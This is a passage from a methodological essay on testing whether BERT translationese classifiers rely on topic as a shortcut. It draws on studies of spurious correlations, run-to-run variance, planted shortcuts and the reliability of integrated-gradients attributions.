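In the second step, researchers have to sample within each cluster. If they balanced each group only as a whole, farming could be mostly T and trade mostly O within the same group, and a classifier could still use topic as a shortcut in the 50% condition. Each cluster should also contribute the same number of paragraphs to all four sets, and the two groups should be the same size. Then the mix of subjects and the shares of O and T stay constant.

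This leaves much of the data unused. Suppose 30,000 paragraphs are available for training and every cluster leans 62 to 38. The 95% set runs out of agreeing paragraphs first, which limits all four sets to about 19,600 paragraphs each. Clusters with an unusual lean contribute less. For example, a cluster that is 80% T can supply only 40% of its paragraphs, because the 50% set needs equal numbers of T and O paragraphs from it.

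If *q* is the percentage of training paragraphs whose topic group predicts their label, the measure is

$$\text{gap}(q) = \text{accuracy on agreeing} - \text{accuracy on conflicting}, \qquad \text{effect}(q) = \text{gap}(q) - \text{gap}(50)$$

The main weakness of comparing agreeing and conflicting paragraphs for a single classifier is that the conflicting paragraphs may simply be harder. The subtraction addresses this because, if they contain fainter traces of translation, they should be harder for the classifier trained at 50% too. All the classifiers are tested on the same paragraphs, so the subtraction also cancels much of the random variation from choosing them.

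### What ideal use of topic would look like

The earlier model of an ideal classifier, with a graded target signal and a topic cue, predicts the size of the effect in each condition. The first row of the table uses the same assumptions as before, and the other two rows each change one.

| Assumptions | 50% | 62% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target signal right 90% of the time | 0 | 7 | 20 | 44 |
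| Target signal right 85% of the time | 0 | 11 | 31 | 64 |
| Target signal right 90% of the time, topic group recognisable in 85% of paragraphs | 0 | 3 | 9 | 15 |

A large effect at 95% isn't a fault in itself. In that condition, the ideal classifier in the first row gets 99% of the agreeing paragraphs right but only 55% of the conflicting ones, and no other classifier would do better on data like the training data.

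The predictions depend heavily on assumptions about two quantities, but researchers can measure both. BERT's accuracy in the 50% condition shows how strong the target signal is when topic can't help. A topic classifier shows how often BERT can recognise the topic group.

If the measured effects match the predicted ones, BERT uses topic about as much as the data justify. If they rise more steeply than predicted, to perhaps 15 points at 62%, that would mean BERT relies on topic more than it should. Hermann and colleagues' results make this plausible if subject matter is much easier to extract than the traces of translation.

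The line might also stay flat up to 80% and rise only at 95%. That would mean BERT can pick up topic without topic labels, but only when the correlation is much stronger than in the parliamentary corpus. The assumption that Borah and colleagues called prudent would then hold only for data more lopsided than their own.

The 95% condition is also a positive control: an effect should appear there if the experiment can detect one. If the line is flat even there, BERT may not be using topic because the traces of translation are easier to learn. Or BERT may be unable to recognise the clusters from a paragraph, in which case the flat result at 62% is uninformative. Training a topic classifier on the same texts would distinguish between these explanations.

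Resampling also changes how strongly features other than topic are linked to T. If members from one party talk mostly about farming, strengthening the link between farming and T also strengthens the link between that party and T. If some clusters lean towards T because of verb forms that translators favour, those verb forms become better predictors in the 95% set. Subtracting the gap at 50% doesn't remove either problem, because both grow with the correlation. Clustering the English versions of the speeches would reduce the problem with verb forms.

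For place names, researchers can use a cleaner method. They can swap names in some of the training paragraphs, using the list of pairs from the previous section, until Spanish places predict T 50%, 62%, 80% or 95% of the time. All four training sets then contain the same speeches with the same traces of translation, and researchers don't have to discard any paragraphs. However, the sets would differ somewhat in how many absurd sentences they contain.

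### What the correlation changes inside the network

Two classifiers trained on different sets might have learned different features, or the same features but weighted them differently. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compares ordinary training with methods that counteract a spurious correlation. One task was to distinguish water birds from land birds in pictures where the background usually indicated the correct answer. On the kind of picture where each network did worst, accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group.

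When they retrained only the last layer of each network on balanced data, the scores became 91.1% and 90.0%. The ordinary network had learned to recognise the birds about as well as the specially trained one, but its last layer had given the background too much weight. Across four image tasks and two text tasks with BERT, the special methods were at most 1 to 2 points better than ordinary training after this retraining.

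Retraining the output layer on topic-balanced paragraphs would also help to interpret a large effect at 95%. If retraining removes the gap, BERT had learned the traces of translation but relied too much on topic. If the gap remains, the problem is in the layers before the output layer.

### The same texts with topic labels

The sanity check and the translationese classifier differ in several ways, including the number of labels and how strongly each label is tied to the text. The test suggested earlier, in which BERT learns to predict which way a paragraph's cluster leans, gives a closer comparison when run on the texts of the 50% set. The topic classifier and the translationese classifier then have the same texts and the same number of labels, but the topic classifier's labels are topic groups instead of O and T.

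Both classifiers can be placed on one scale, namely how often their answers match the topic group of a test paragraph. For the translationese classifier, T counts as a match in a T-leaning cluster and O in an O-leaning one. It matches the group when it is right about an agreeing paragraph or wrong about a conflicting one. Half the balanced test set is agreeing, so

$$\text{match rate} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{acc}_{\text{agreeing}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \text{acc}_{\text{conflicting}}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{gap}$$

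A gap of 7 points therefore gives a match rate of 53.5%, and a gap of 44 points gives 72%. The topic classifier might well match the group 85% of the time. Borah and colleagues measured the topic classifier's match rate, but their conclusion is about how far the match rate calculated from the gap rises above 50%.

Researchers could also test whether how well BERT learns a division of the topic clusters predicts how much a translationese classifier relies on it. Since resampling creates the correlation between topic and label, they can divide the clusters into two groups in many ways, and some divisions will be easier to learn than others. For each of ten divisions, they could train a topic classifier on balanced texts and a translationese classifier on texts where the division predicts the label 80% of the time. If the translationese classifiers rely most on the divisions that the topic classifiers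 learn best, a successful sanity check is evidence that BERT uses topic as a shortcut. The theory of relative extractability predicts this result, because the target signal is the same each time. If the two measures are unrelated, the sanity check provides very little evidence about the translationese classifier.

### How much two training runs can differ

Each condition would need more than one run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same natural language inference data, varying only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test.

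They then tested the models on sentence pairs built to expose reliance on shared words. In one kind, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, as in the judge and lawyer example above. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Accuracy on another kind ranged from 4% to 76%. Depending on which model they tested, a researcher could have concluded that BERT always relies on shared words or that it usually doesn't.

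Like the 100 models, the translationese classifier may vary between runs in ways that its test accuracy doesn't show. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.2% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points over five runs. This accuracy is as stable as the 100 models' scores on the standard test, but that stability is not evidence that the five classifiers rely on topic to the same extent.

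The number of runs needed depends on how much the gap varies between runs. If the gap has a standard deviation of *s* and each condition has *n* runs, the standard error of the estimated effect is *s*√(2/*n*). With *s* = 5 points, five runs give a standard error of 3.2 points, which is too large to measure a 7-point effect with much confidence. Twenty runs reduce it to 1.6 points. If *s* were 17 points, even twenty runs would leave a standard error of 5.4 points.

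At 62%, the true variation is probably smaller than 17 points, because over a third of the training paragraphs are conflicting and training penalises mistakes on them. At 95%, only one paragraph in twenty is conflicting, so the runs can differ more.

An average could also be misleading if the runs fall into distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) discusses later work that divided the 100 models by whether they handled the misleading pairs well or badly. It reports that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. If classifiers trained on O and T also fell into two groups, an average effect of 7 points could come from half the runs using topic heavily and half ignoring it. Plotting every run would show whether this happened.

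### Actor names in film reviews

Nobody seems to have run this experiment on translationese, but researchers have run similar ones with planted shortcuts, which are cues they insert into the training data. They therefore know what the cues are and how strongly they predict the label.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to label two-sentence excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. In a small share of the 24,862 training excerpts, they replaced the actor's name with a chosen one. In one version, they put Morgan Freeman's name in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. They then tested the model by putting each name into both positive and negative reviews and comparing the model's accuracy with its accuracy on the original names.

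With planted names in 0.3% of the training reviews, the results averaged over four pairs of actors were:

| Test reviews | "Positive" actor | Original actor | "Negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Negative | 33% | 70% | 87% |

When the share was 1%, or about 250 reviews, GPT-2 relied almost completely on the names. It correctly classified only 1% to 7% of the negative reviews when they mentioned the "positive" actor, compared with 72% to 83% with the original names. The model learned this connection even though no training label identified the actor.

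An ideal classifier would also have relied on the name, because the name predicted the sentiment in every training review that contained it, while two sentences of a review were enough for only about 77% accuracy.

Names that predict sentiment imperfectly are more relevant to topic. Eshuijs and colleagues planted names in 0.1% of the reviews and let 20% of these contradict the name's usual sentiment. Accuracy still fell by 4 points on reviews where the name suggested the wrong sentiment. An ideal classifier that treated the name as 80% reliable would have lost about 35 points, according to the same graded model as before. GPT-2 probably used the name less than this because the name had appeared only about 25 times.

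The 4-point figure is also uncertain, because the four pairs of actors gave very different results at this frequency. Even when the names were perfectly reliable, accuracy on negative reviews fell by 16 points with Morgan Freeman and 15 with Cate Blanchett, but by less than 1 point with Meryl Streep or Tom Hanks. These runs differed in both name and training randomness, so the spread could come from either.

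Every paragraph has a topic, so BERT gets thousands of examples from which to learn topic, compared with 25 for a planted name. Three other differences make topic a less likely shortcut. It is spread over many words, it predicts the label only 62% of the time, and the traces of translation predict the label much better than two sentences predict the sentiment of a film review. The study makes it credible that a model can learn an unreliable cue that nobody labelled, but it does not show how large the effect of topic would be.

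Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the shortcut to a few attention heads in one of their models. These heads, which move information between words, responded to the name and pushed the output towards one label. With them disabled, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, and accuracy on the original reviews changed by less than a point. A broader pattern such as topic might involve more components.

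*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) varied the strength of shortcuts planted in BERT's training data, with five training runs per setting. The shortcuts were cues based on the occurrence of particular words, on style, or on concepts. At full strength, all three kinds caused a large drop in accuracy on test sets designed to expose them. As the cues became more evenly spread over the labels, their influence on BERT shrank. The four training sets should produce the same general pattern if BERT uses topic as a shortcut. However, the labels in that study were emotions and ratings, so its results don't provide an effect size for an alignment of 0.62.

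### Testing word attributions on planted words

Researchers can also use planted shortcuts to test integrated gradients, the method behind the place-name finding. If they know which word a classifier relies on, they can check whether the method ranks that word first.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in BERT's training data. They used short film reviews of about 20 tokens, long ones about ten times that length, and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of real texts that had invented tokens inserted at random positions. In the simplest version, one token always indicated the first label and another the second. In a harder version, both tokens appeared and their order determined the label.

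Two checks came before the tests of attribution methods. BERT trained on the mixed data correctly classified at least 99.7% of new texts containing the planted tokens, so it had learned the rule. BERT trained on the original data correctly classified 50% of the same texts, so nothing else in them indicated the correct answer. The planted tokens therefore had to be the most important words in these texts.

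The table shows how many of the planted tokens each method ranked at the top. The three figures in each cell are for short reviews, long reviews and comments.

| Method | One planted token | Ordered pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 99% / 99% / 99% | 100% / 96% / 100% |
| LIME | 98% / 99% / 100% | 77% / 71% / 78% |
| Integrated gradients, mask token as baseline | 71% / 99% / 69% | 71% / 61% / 47% |
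| Integrated gradients, padding token as baseline | 79% / 28% / 36% | 14% / 27% / 18% |

Gradient length measures how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in a word's vector. LIME blanks out random words many times and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. Each result comes from one trained model, so small differences mean little, but the last row is far too weak for chance to explain.

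The last row shows the setting that Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues used. They averaged the scores across each word's vector, while Bastings and colleagues summed them, but both methods rank the words of a text in the same order. In the long reviews, this setting gave an irrelevant word the top score 72% of the time, even though a single token determined the answer. The translationese paragraphs average 80 tokens, which puts them between the short and long reviews in length.

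Eshuijs and colleagues also found that integrated gradients performed weakly on GPT-2. They compared the scores it gave a planted actor's name with those it gave random names in the same reviews. It separated the two less well than LIME or their own method, which follows the attention heads.

Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues averaged each word's score over the test set, which may cancel some of the errors that these studies measured in single texts. Averaging wouldn't cancel a consistent bias, such as a tendency to score certain kinds of word highly regardless of how the classifier uses them.

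### Attributions to cues that a model ignores

Bastings and colleagues mainly tested whether a method finds a cue that the model uses. For the place names, false positives are at least as important, because a method might give "bilbao" a high score even if the classifier hardly uses it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured this error in image classifiers. They added a visible tag to every training image of one class, for example a hospital's initials on the X-rays of the youngest patients. To check whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes and counted how many it then placed in the tag's class. They classified a network as relying on the tag if more than 85% of these images switched, and as ignoring it if fewer than 10% did.

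They then applied integrated gradients to images with the tag and compared the result with a map that highlights only the tag. A similarity of 1 means a perfect match, and two random images score close to 0.

| Task | Network that relied on the tag | Network that ignored the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 |

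Integrated gradients highlighted the tag in the dog pictures almost as clearly when the network ignored it as when the network used it. Part of the reason may be that the method multiplies the network's response by the difference between the input and the baseline, so a conspicuous tag can get a high score even if the network responds to it weakly. In text, a word whose vector is far from the padding token's could get a high score for the same reason.

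Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed network. When the network relied on a planted cue, people who saw no explanations gave it a median rating of 4. Those who saw attribution maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about such cues. Only people who had been warned and saw explanations that scored named concepts, such as "stripes", rejected it, with a median of 2.

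They conclude that explanations are ineffective when nobody knows what cue to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this for some methods, which it evaluates by comparing explanations from models with and without the spurious correlation. The results from Adebayo and colleagues are somewhat consistent with this view. On images without the tag, the integrated-gradients maps of the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak. The maps therefore differed, although a person looking at one of them would not have known why.

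### What follows for the place names

The high scores of "nicaragua" and "bilbao" are weaker evidence for the place-name finding than they seemed, because these results show that the same method with the same baseline often gives its highest score to a word that doesn't matter. The finding is still supported by the fact that Spanish places predict T in the parliamentary data, and by the two to three point drop in accuracy when Borah and colleagues masked the names.

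The scores after masking are no more reliable. Borah and colleagues take them as a sign that BERT learns features closer to real translationese when trained on masked text. No place names appear in the top twenty words for T, which could mean that BERT no longer uses Spanish places, or that the method missed the ones the name tagger left in the text. The tagger did leave some names in, since the top twenty for O still contain a few place-name tokens, such as "alpen".

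The training sets with swapped place names would test this directly. In the 50% set, Spanish places don't predict T, so training on it shouldn't teach a classifier to use them. If "bilbao" still scores about 0.5 there, the original score was probably a false alarm. If it scores close to zero there and its score rises with the correlation, the method is detecting something BERT learned from the data. Researchers should run the same comparison with gradient length, which did best on BERT. Gradient length doesn't show whether a word pushes the prediction towards O or T, but swapping the names in the test paragraphs would.
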